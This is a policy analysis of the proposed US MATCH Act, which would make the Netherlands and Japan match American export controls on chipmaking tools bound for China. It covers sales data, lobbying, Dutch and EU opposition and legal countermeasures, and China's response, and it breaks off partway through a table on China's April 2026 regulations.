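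Supporters also cite the first Trump administration's work with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep EUV lithography scanners out of China. The Select Committee says that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale, and concludes that export controls work when governments apply them early and to the whole country. But EUV was an unusually easy case, because only one company made the machines and China did not yet have any, whereas Chinese plants already have many immersion scanners.

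### Two gaps in the present rules

The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts describes two problems: many controls apply only to named companies, which can use front companies to avoid them, and allied companies can sell and service tools that American companies cannot.

ASML's sales figures illustrate the problem with controls on particular buyers. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's better immersion scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for those models fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese plants could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Select Committee suspects that some of these scanners went to advanced plants, but writes only that buyers "could be diverting" them.

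| China's share of ASML's sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

In its April report, the committee says China's share of all ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 to 70 percent, but those figures cover only immersion scanners. China's share of ASML's total sales by revenue in 2024 was lower, at 36 percent, because EUV scanners cost far more and none went to China.

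American companies have used the same gap. Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to the wider group of companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee thinks Lam may have moved sales from restricted companies to substitutes that the US had not yet listed, but it does not accuse Lam of breaking the law. A countrywide control could have prevented this if it had covered Lam's machines, whereas closer alignment with the Netherlands and Japan would not have.

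Supporters also argue that a countrywide control is easier to enforce, because officials would only need to know that a machine is going to China, not which plant it ends up in. The plant is hard to check because American officials need Beijing's permission to visit, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort them.

The committee argues that broad controls would not make China try harder to build its own machines, because China is already trying as hard as it can. It also argues that narrow controls let Chinese toolmakers replace foreign machines one type at a time while they learn from busy plants, whereas a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once with fewer customers to learn from. This is a plausible account of how toolmakers improve, but a ban would also leave Chinese plants with no alternative to Chinese machines, which could give Chinese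 toolmakers more customers for the tools they can already build.

### Why supporters want a deadline

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the committee, gave the fullest account of why talks had failed. In remarks his office published as *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), he said the first Trump administration had obtained a signed agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments, while the Biden administration had relied on trust. He said American companies had accepted controls believing that allies would follow, but the allies did not.

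Both allies introduced controls in 2023 and extended them later. McCaul's complaint is wrong about the most advanced machines, but fair about servicing and about ordinary equipment going to restricted companies, where neither country has matched the American rules.

Delay in updating controls is a stronger argument for a deadline. In October 2024 the Select Committee's leaders wrote to the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if they took "a year or more to update". The Dutch government took almost a year to follow BIS in restricting older immersion scanners, and Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. The bill's deadline would also give those companies notice of new controls.

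The endorsers agree that the United States should act alone if it must, but some put more weight on diplomacy than others. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports "partnering with our allies first". Hammond accuses foreign suppliers of profiting from American restrictions and wants Washington to close the gaps itself if allies don't match the controls. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, wants to hold allies' "feet to the fire". FDD Action adds that a statute would stop a president from bargaining the controls away.

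In 2025 the Select Committee proposed lower tariffs or joint investment as rewards for allies that aligned their rules, and US jurisdiction over foreign machines as pressure on those that did not. The bill makes the pressure compulsory but leaves the rewards to the administration. In other respects it is milder than the committee's proposal, which included countrywide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. The Select Committee also wanted a presumption of denial for licences, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote into the bill in April.

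McCaul described the bill as stricter than the text before the committee. He told members that allies would have 150 days to sign an agreement, and that otherwise the machines could "never be sold to China". The committee version gives allies 240 days, requires them to adopt matching controls but not to sign an agreement, and allows licences in some cases.

### Did allied companies take American sales?

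Ricketts' office states as fact that allied companies are making the sales that American companies had to give up. McCaul went further and said that foreign companies sell China the "exact same tools" that American companies may not sell there. The Democrats' version of the Senate announcement, *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, mentions "multilateral gaps" that let China buy tools from allied firms but does not claim that those firms took American sales.

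The main evidence comes from the Select Committee's 2025 report. Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML gave the committee sales figures for their financial years 2022 to 2024. The committee counted sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list when they bought the equipment.

| Sales to Chinese companies under restriction at the time | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
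| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | about $1.8 billion | $786 million | about −$1 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion | more than +$2.8 billion |

The committee published the 2024 amounts. The 2022 amounts follow from its statements that the American total fell by 56 percent and the other total more than tripled.

American companies therefore lost about $1 billion a year in sales to these customers, while allied companies gained nearly three times as much. Most of that gain cannot have come from backfilling, in which allied companies replace lost American sales. ASML made $2.98 billion of the 2024 sales, mainly from lithography, where the committee says American toolmakers do not challenge it. A Chinese plant that cannot buy an etcher from Lam cannot use a lithography scanner instead.

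Tokyo Electron is a better candidate for backfilling, because it competes directly with the American toolmakers. It sold $1.23 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, and some of those sales may well have replaced American ones. But the committee did not publish sales by type of machine or by customer. To prove backfilling, it would have to show, for example, that YMTC bought etchers from Lam before BIS listed YMTC and similar ones from Tokyo Electron afterwards. The April 2026 report repeats the 2025 figures and has no such comparison either.

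There are other reasons to treat the totals with care:

- **The list grew.** YMTC's purchases counted only after its listing. ASML's total would have risen in 2023 even if it had sold YMTC the same amount every year.
- **"Restricted" is a broad label.** The committee combined the Entity List with a Treasury list that limits investment and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. An American toolmaker does not need a licence just because a customer is on one of the last two.
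- **Other customers cut back.** Some toolmakers told the committee that buyers elsewhere reduced spending in 2023, so they filled old Chinese orders instead. That would have raised sales to China without any change in export rules.
- **Applied Materials counted differently.** The company used the restriction list as it stood in November 2024, so its figures can include sales from before a customer's listing.

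The contrast between American and allied companies is smaller by another measure. In 2024, Lam and KLA earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from companies that were under restrictions by February 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 percent from the same group. But the American companies made most of those sales before the United States listed the buyers, several of which it added only in December 2024. The allied companies were much freer to keep selling to them after the listings.

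The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA still earned $19 billion across China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34 percent. American companies also make tools in countries such as Malaysia, so US export statistics alone would exaggerate their losses.

Early figures for 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the decline from 2024 was a lasting change or a delay in orders.

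### Fairness for American toolmakers

Ricketts says the present rules put "American companies last". Lam needs a US licence to sell an etcher to YMTC, while Tokyo Electron can ship many similar machines from Japan without one. His argument does not depend on proof of backfilling, because the two companies would be competing under different rules even if YMTC never replaced an American machine with a Japanese one. The Select Committee argues that toolmakers in all the supplier countries should share the "short-term pain" of controls.

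The rules on American companies are less absolute than McCaul suggested. BIS kept granting licences to supply SMIC after putting it on the Entity List. Two toolmakers, which the Select Committee does not name, applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 149. The committee thinks most of these were probably for less advanced equipment.

The bill would make the rules more equal mainly by restricting foreign companies, so Lam would not regain YMTC as a customer. Lam could even lose sales if officials put one of its etchers on the countrywide list, because it would then need a licence to sell that machine to ordinary Chinese plants that can buy it freely today. Lam would benefit only indirectly, because Tokyo Electron would earn less from China to spend on developing new machines.

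Moolenaar argues that toolmakers would find other customers, because chip companies would build their next plants in the United States and allied countries. The Select Committee quotes two chief executives in support. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said in 2022 that if China could not grow, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Rick Wallace of KLA told investors much the same. Both spoke when China provided about a quarter of the five companies' revenue, but by 2024 its share was 39 percent, so the companies had more revenue to lose.

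### What American companies wanted

On the day of the committee vote, Reuters cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, was a driving force behind the bill. Freifeld's *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* reported that the company's representatives worked with lawmakers throughout the drafting. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held closed-door meetings with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Micron told lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar energy. The company did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

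Micron also has a commercial interest in the bill, which would hold back two fast-growing competitors, CXMT and YMTC. Micron buys chipmaking machines but does not sell them, so it would lose no equipment sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept both competitors on the list of restricted companies when it shortened the list in April, but there is no public evidence that Micron asked for this. Two of the four senators behind the bill, Risch and Schumer, represent Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and New York, where it is building a very large plant.

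Other American companies may want more Chinese memory on the market. The Select Committee notes that a shortage led Qualcomm, Dell and HP to approve CXMT as a supplier. The committee fears that Chinese producers will grow during the shortage and then sell below cost when it ends. None of the three companies appears to have taken a public position on the bill.

The American toolmakers' position is harder to establish. One of Freifeld's sources said that Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were all lobbying on the bill, but Freifeld does not report what any of them wanted. A lobbying disclosure reproduced by Quiver Quantitative (2026) shows that Applied Materials spent $760,000 in the first quarter of 2026 lobbying on the "Match Act", tariffs, immigration and several other issues. The quarter ended two days before Baumgartner introduced the bill, so the company must have been lobbying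 on a draft.

Such filings show what a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported after the committee vote that industry had already raised concerns about new limits on tool shipments. The toolmakers could reasonably want only part of the bill, since rules that bind Tokyo Electron would help Lam, but a wider countrywide ban would hurt both.

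## The objections of allied governments and ASML

The Netherlands, home of ASML, has led the opposition to the MATCH Act among US allies. The Dutch government accepts that some chipmaking technology is a security risk and has restricted its export since 2023. It objects to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell from the Netherlands, and to the scope of the proposed restrictions.

### The Dutch argument

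In November 2026 a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules. The spokesperson called extraterritorial measures, meaning laws that a state applies outside its own borders, "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

An official deciding on an export licence has to judge how dangerous the sale is, and whether refusing it is worth the harm to domestic industry and to relations with the buyer's country. In the European Union, national governments make that judgment, even for goods on the common EU list. A Dutch minister who refuses a sale can be questioned about it in the Dutch parliament. Officials at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answer to Congress and the president, and the bill would exempt their decisions from ordinary court review.

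The bill's sponsors could reply that Dutch officials would still issue the licences if Dutch rules matched American ones. But those officials would have to presume denial for sales they now judge case by case, so they would lose most of their discretion.

The Dutch government also points to the controls it already has. It announced national restrictions on chipmaking equipment in a letter to parliament of 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023), citing the importance of chips for future military uses, and has extended the restrictions several times since. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), it prefers targeted licensing to blanket restrictions and thinks export controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily.

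European critics also say that US policy is inconsistent. IO+ notes that Nvidia still sells advanced AI chips to China, and reports that Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, two members of the European Parliament, think selective enforcement could erode European trust. BIS reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case, and the Dutch government does the same for ASML's 1980i scanner, but the bill would make the Dutch presume denial for the scanner. Many of the bill's supporters in Congress want to restrict the chips as well, so the inconsistency lies mostly between Congress and the administration, though the Dutch government has to deal with both.

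The weakest part of the Dutch case is the claim that existing controls are enough, because Chinese orders for the 1980i surged and the controls leave a gap on servicing. These problems help explain why Congress lost patience, but they don't affect the argument about who should decide.

### From lobbying to open opposition

The bill came up in the Dutch parliament within days. Michiel Hoogeveen, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister and a member of the social-liberal party D66, exchanged written questions and answers about it between 10 April and 12 May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). The government's opposition was public by 18 May, and IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reported that US pressure concerned maintenance and support as well as sales. MPs also asked about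 a press report that possible restrictions on ASML had come up during the Dutch king's visit to the United States. Sjoerdsma confirmed on 15 June that he knew of the report (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*).

Later that month, about a week after Baumgartner offered his text as an amendment to the defence bill, Sjoerdsma went to Washington, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It was the second visit by Dutch cabinet members in a short period. The minister seemed mainly irritated after his talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

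On 24 September, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise with President Trump. A deal with the administration would have been valuable because its officials would apply the law, but it could not stop Congress from passing the bill. By November, negotiators were discussing whether to attach the bill to the NDAA.

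The Dutch then became much more outspoken. On 25 November, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said he opposed unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects and that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions. His remarks were reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet that had an interest in publicising a quarrel between allies. However, they match what his ministry had told Politico a week earlier, so there is little reason to doubt them.

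The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He called the bill a matter of national interest with large consequences for the rest of the EU (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet over Match Act*).

Sjoerdsma also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That would depend on whether US officials restrict dry scanners, which the bill does not name. Officials could well list them under the bill's general test, since CSIS estimates that China makes about 1 percent of the lithography machines it needs. ASML could then sell new machines to Chinese-owned plants only where BIS or the Dutch government made an exception.

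In the same debate Hoogeveen proposed a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill "in this form". MPs from parties as far apart as the Socialist Party and the conservative Calvinist SGP signed it. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) names only one MP present who did not sign, Raymond de Roon of the far-right PVV. The motion described Dutch policy as very strict and the bill as unacceptable in its current form, but did not rule out a milder law.

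The Dutch parliament's foreign trade committee then wrote directly to Congress, which is unusual for a national parliament. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that the law would replace partnership with coercion. The committee also argued that the United States could damage the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

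Jetten himself criticised the bill on 2 December while appearing with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. He called it "extremely unwise" and said that existing agreements already dealt with concerns about exports of advanced technology. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reported the remarks, predicted a vote in mid-December and put the chance of defeating the bill close to zero while it remained part of the NDAA. On 4 December Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). News came the same day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill in the NDAA.

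Sjoerdsma told parliament that if Congress passed the act, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, citing Reuters). That request might succeed, because the June draft gives officials several grounds for waiting, such as the lack of a date for extending US rules to foreign machines. An administration that wanted good relations with The Hague could delay for a long time without openly defying Congress. But ASML could not rely on the delay lasting, because a later administration could enforce the law.

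### Support from Germany, France and the European Commission

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Several ministers raised the issue with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with the United States through dialogue and on an equal footing.

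The Dutch received less help than this in 2023. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the largest EU member states worried more about the effect of American subsidies on their car industries and saw ASML mainly as something to bargain with.

Germany has its own reasons to object. If ASML sold fewer scanners to China, it would order less from two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Officials could also restrict Zeiss's optics directly. France was more cautious in public. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the government was worried but would see what Congress decided.

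Šefčovič also said that European controls are effective and "there is no leakage". If he meant illegal exports, American officials seem to disagree. In July the Dutch foreign ministry answered questions from Hoogeveen about a report that the United States had accused ASML of selling EUV technology to China (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). The accusation does not prove that the sale happened. In any case, the bill's supporters complain mostly about sales that Dutch law allows, which stricter enforcement would not prevent.

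### What ASML and Zeiss have said

ASML has criticised the bill. According to Stanciuc, the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

In 2024, soon after he retired as ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink told a Dutch radio station that ideology, not facts or data, was driving the restrictions on China. His 2022 remark about plants being built elsewhere, which the bill's supporters quote, is consistent with this criticism, because ASML might recover much of its lost business and still think the policy mistaken.

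Zeiss warned that the measures would put a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and could disrupt global supply chains. The House committee's changes strengthen the first complaint, because they exempted several tools that American and Japanese companies make but kept the ban on every useful immersion scanner, which no American company makes. American companies would still face restrictions on other equipment, and they have followed stricter servicing rules for years, so the burden on European companies comes partly from having to meet similar rules. But the remaining ban on named tools would fall mainly on one Dutch company and its suppliers.

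### Japan and South Korea

Japan faces the same deadline as the Netherlands, but its interests are easier to establish than its government's position. Nikon and Tokyo Electron both make machines that the bill would restrict. According to Benson and Linafelter of CSIS, Japan discreetly limited supplies to advanced Chinese plants while trying to avoid retaliation from Beijing. A government with that strategy may prefer to leave the objections to the Dutch.

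Japan might also decide differently from the Netherlands. It could match US controls and continue to license its exports itself. But the Dutch decision would still affect Japan, because if the Netherlands refused to match the controls, Japanese engineers would remain subject to the servicing rule in the House texts.

South Korea has mixed interests in the bill, which could complicate supplies to Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China but would also hold back the two companies' Chinese competitors.

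### How the Dutch responded to earlier pressure

The Netherlands has objected to American demands before and then met many of them. In early 2023 its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the country would not "summarily accept" new US restrictions, as Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* reported. A few months later the government announced its own restrictions, coordinated with the United States and Japan, according to OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023). Both sides of the present debate can cite this episode, because the three governments reached an understanding without a US law that applied to Dutch machines, but did so under heavy pressure. IEP Bocconi claims that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations.

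The October 2023 rule on older immersion scanners is a clearer test of whether the United States compelled the Dutch, because BIS simply claimed authority over the machines. Dutch MPs objected that the United States had changed the rules on its own, and Schreinemacher said she would raise the matter with the EU, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. D66, now the trade minister's party, was among the critics. In September 2024 the Dutch government still introduced a licence requirement for the same scanners, a step the South China Morning Post described as aligning Dutch rules with the unilateral American ones.

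Compulsion therefore worked, at least on paper. The Dutch government had good reason to give way, because imposing its own licence requirement let it take licensing decisions back from BIS. The MATCH Act uses the same incentive but requires much more in return.

Talks have had limited success in restricting the servicing of chipmaking machines. In April 2024 the Biden administration sent a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as it pressed the Dutch to stop servicing certain machines in China (Fortune, 2024). More than two and a half years later, Dutch rules still do not cover servicing itself. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, threatened in June 2025 to act unilaterally if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not fall in line. Supporters of the bill can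 fairly say that requests and vague threats have not closed this gap.

### The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

ChinaTalk cites a case from the 1980s as a warning. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that was to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment with American technology under licence. ChinaTalk mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, but the licensees are the closer parallel to ASML. They were independent European manufacturers, and Washington claimed authority over them because their products used American technology.

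European governments had some sympathy with Reagan over Poland but rejected the order. France told companies on its territory to honour their contracts, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to obey the Americans. In September a court in The Hague rejected the American claim of jurisdiction over a sale by Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, and ordered it to deliver the equipment, which was bound for the Soviet Union. Washington retaliated by denying American oil and gas technology to companies that had shipped equipment. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, less than five months after extending it. He cited a new understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied having joined it.

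| | Pipeline order of 1982 | MATCH Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| European companies affected | American subsidiaries and makers using American technology under licence | Makers of covered machines with American technology, parts or chips presumed to come from American tools |
| Notice | None, and it applied to existing contracts | 240 days, or up to 300 with the waiver |
| What Europe stood to lose | A gas supply and equipment orders | Equipment orders and service contracts |
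| Who could withdraw it | The president | Congress, though officials would have some discretion |

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the bill would end the way Reagan's pipeline order did. It notes that Washington has discussed these controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments for years, whereas Reagan consulted little before his order. It also argues that the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while the bill threatens only the interests of particular companies. Sjoerdsma would dispute that last point. He told parliament that Europe must not fall behind in semiconductors and tied the issue to its ambitions in AI, but losing sales to China would still harm Europe less than a gas shortage.

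ChinaTalk also replies that allies have already accepted American jurisdiction over chip tools. It says the Dutch and Japanese governments have implicitly let the United States use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop banned tools from reaching China through other countries. ASML also complied with the October 2023 rule until the Dutch government replaced it. But this consent is limited. The Dutch government objected in 2023, and in December 2024 BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, so neither government had to accept the US authority over exports from its own territory that the MATCH Act would claim.

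A more important difference from 1982 is that ASML depends more on American supplies than the European turbine makers did. A turbine maker could finish a Soviet order with designs and parts it already had. ASML needs a continuing supply of American components for all its scanners, so even if the Dutch government ordered it to keep selling to China, it could hardly risk obeying.

American chipmakers such as Intel and Micron also depend on ASML for EUV scanners. The Dutch parliament made a similar point in its letter, writing that transatlantic interdependence is nowhere more evident than in semiconductors. But the Dutch would find it hard to use this dependence as leverage, since withholding the scanners would hurt ASML and turn a dispute over China into one between allies.

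### What the EU could do in law

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, counters US laws that reach foreign companies, but it does not currently cover export controls on chipmaking tools. The EU adopted it in 1996, when Congress was penalising foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses that the laws cause them.

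The annex to the EU's blocking statute, which the Commission updated in 2018 after Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, lists only US measures on Cuba and Iran. It does not include the Export Control Reform Act or the EAR. The Commission could add the MATCH Act through a delegated act, which would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

Listing the act might leave ASML worse off. If BIS refused a licence for a 1980i and ASML cancelled the sale for that reason, ASML would break EU law. If it shipped the scanner anyway, BIS could fine it or cut off its supply of American parts. The Commission can exempt a company that would otherwise suffer serious damage, and ASML would have a strong case, but the exemption would allow it to comply with the US restrictions.

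The statute's record is not encouraging either. Most large European companies left Iran after 2018 because they cared more about the American market. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company does not normally have to explain why it ended a contract. If evidence suggests that the company was obeying a foreign law listed in the statute, it must show that it was not. European law also cannot compel Cymer to ship lasers from California.

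The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the case better. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act would do something very similar by threatening Dutch exports unless the Netherlands adopted particular controls. The US government would presumably answer that export controls are security measures and that the EU should not treat them as trade pressure.

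Using the instrument would take months. The Commission would have to investigate, and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree that coercion had taken place. The EU would then have to try to negotiate before it could respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on American companies' access to public contracts. These measures would impose economic costs on the United States for its policy, but ASML would still be subject to US rules.

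If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government will work with the EU to limit the effects and consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is preparing for a trade confrontation. Five governments that support the Dutch in a meeting might not all vote for tariffs that could lead the US to impose its own.

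### Whether agreement could achieve more

Benson and Linafelter's CSIS analysis makes the fullest case for relying on allies' consent. They argue that turning discreet cooperation into an American mandate would make it harder for allied governments to cooperate. A Dutch minister who can quietly refuse an export licence would find the same refusal harder to defend at home once Congress had publicly demanded it, especially after American tariffs on European goods and threats against a NATO ally's territory.

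ChinaTalk draws the opposite conclusion from the same quarrels, arguing that allies who did not break with Washington over Greenland will not do so over a few lines of export rules. The bill alone probably would not cause a rupture, but the United States would also need Dutch help to enforce it. BIS would have to learn which machines ASML ships and what its engineers do in Chinese plants, and Dutch officials are far better placed to find out.

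CSIS also doubts that BIS could negotiate the agreements the bill calls for. Experienced staff have left, and the bureau has cut back travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings and contact with foreign governments. The lost expertise is a problem for both approaches, since officials would also need it to judge whether Dutch or Japanese controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones. The EU has no central enforcement body to negotiate with, so the Netherlands would face any Chinese retaliation alone.

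A weaker CSIS objection, from Benson and Linafelter, is that matching controls would require slow and difficult legislation in both the Netherlands and Japan. Ministries in both countries issued their 2023 controls as regulations, and the Dutch government has since added machines in the same way. New legislation might well be necessary, though, to ban servicing work or ordinary goods for named Chinese companies.

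The CSIS paper says less about what Washington should do instead. It recommends giving allied governments a real say and exporting more critical technology to China so that China stays dependent on it. That would preserve some leverage, because scanners need parts and service for years after delivery. But it would also help Chinese plants expand in the meantime, and the leverage is of little use if allied governments never agree to use it. The proposal includes no way to end Dutch and Japanese servicing of advanced Chinese plants, which years of talks have failed to stop.

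The two positions leave some room for a deal. A Dutch government could use the flexibility in the June draft to stop supplying and servicing advanced Chinese plants without passing a law aimed at China. But every published version of the bill also requires a near-total halt to immersion scanner sales to ordinary chipmakers, which a Dutch government would find much harder to accept. Šefčovič offered closer coordination but did not say what Europe would give up in return for a milder law.

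## China's objections and countermeasures

The Chinese government opposes the MATCH Act on some of the same grounds as the Dutch government, but it has also threatened to retaliate. On 25 April 2026, three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published its spokesperson's response to the vote. The spokesperson accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls" and said the committee's bills, if they became law, would severely undermine the international trade order and disrupt global chip supply chains. The spokesperson added that China would follow the bills through Congress, assess their effect on its interests and "decisively take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

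The statement did not specify the measures, which would depend on the bills becoming law. It covered all the export-control bills the committee had approved, so it did not discuss the MATCH Act's deadline for allies or its limits on servicing.

Beijing repeated the criticism in May as President Trump arrived to meet President Xi Jinping. The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing* quotes a complaint about "malicious blocking and suppression" of Chinese industry. In July, after reports that the Senate would put the bill into the NDAA, Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic US matter but objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill. He did not threaten countermeasures in the remarks Chow quotes.

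On 4 December People's Daily Online linked the bill to Chinese regulations issued in April that let the government act against foreign laws of this kind. The article is commentary in a state outlet, not a government decision, but the regulations are the legal tool Beijing would be most likely to use.

### Beijing's argument

Chinese officials complain that the United States treats ordinary trade as a security threat. They do not object to export controls as such, since China has many of its own. The complaint is most persuasive for immersion scanners going to ordinary plants with no link to the army or to SMIC, although the bill's sponsors fear that companies would move the scanners later. But China also defines security broadly. In August MOFCOM opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that use foreign software, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures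 against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026).

China's second objection is to what its officials call "long-arm jurisdiction", US rules that reach trade between China and other countries. An article in People's Daily Online argues that Washington would use a domestic law to dictate policy to sovereign states, regardless of their interests. The Dutch government makes nearly the same argument, and the article relies heavily on Dutch and EU statements.

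But China now makes similar claims over other countries' trade. In October 2025 it announced licence rules for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1 percent of the product's value, or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The rules closely resembled the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reported that in June 2026 MOFCOM put ten American companies on its export control list and forbade people in every country to supply them with Chinese dual-use goods. Beijing presents such measures as defensive. That may explain why it adopted them, but they still weaken its objection in principle to controls on other countries' trade.

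Beijing's third objection, about supply chains, has some independent support. CSIS warns that disruption to memory chips made in China could affect large data-centre companies and electronics makers elsewhere. But Chinese retaliation would add to the disruption, especially if Beijing again restricted materials that chipmakers and carmakers need.

### The April regulations

The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted its regulations against improper foreign jurisdiction, which lawyers call Decree 835, on 7 April 2026, five days after Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act. It published them on 13 April and they took effect that day, according to *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026), a notice from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre. Some law firms give 7 April as the effective date.

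The decree was probably not a response to the bill. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, describes the decree as legal infrastructure that Beijing built during a truce with Washington, after a 2025 dispute over the BIS rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms.

Before using the decree, the Ministry of Justice and other departments must decide whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider whether it breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an adequate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or Chinese companies. They may also consider "other relevant factors", which gives them wide discretion. Tang points out in *From Legality to Justification* that a foreign state must therefore show that its claim is justified as well as lawful, and asks how Chinese officials will distinguish the two.

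The MATCH Act would give them an easy case, because the American connection to a Dutch scanner could be a single chip.

Once the ministry announces its finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure or help carry it out. The government can then use several other tools, which are described in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*.

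| Tool | Whom it affects | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| State countermeasures | The foreign country | Restrict trade, investment, travel and cooperation |
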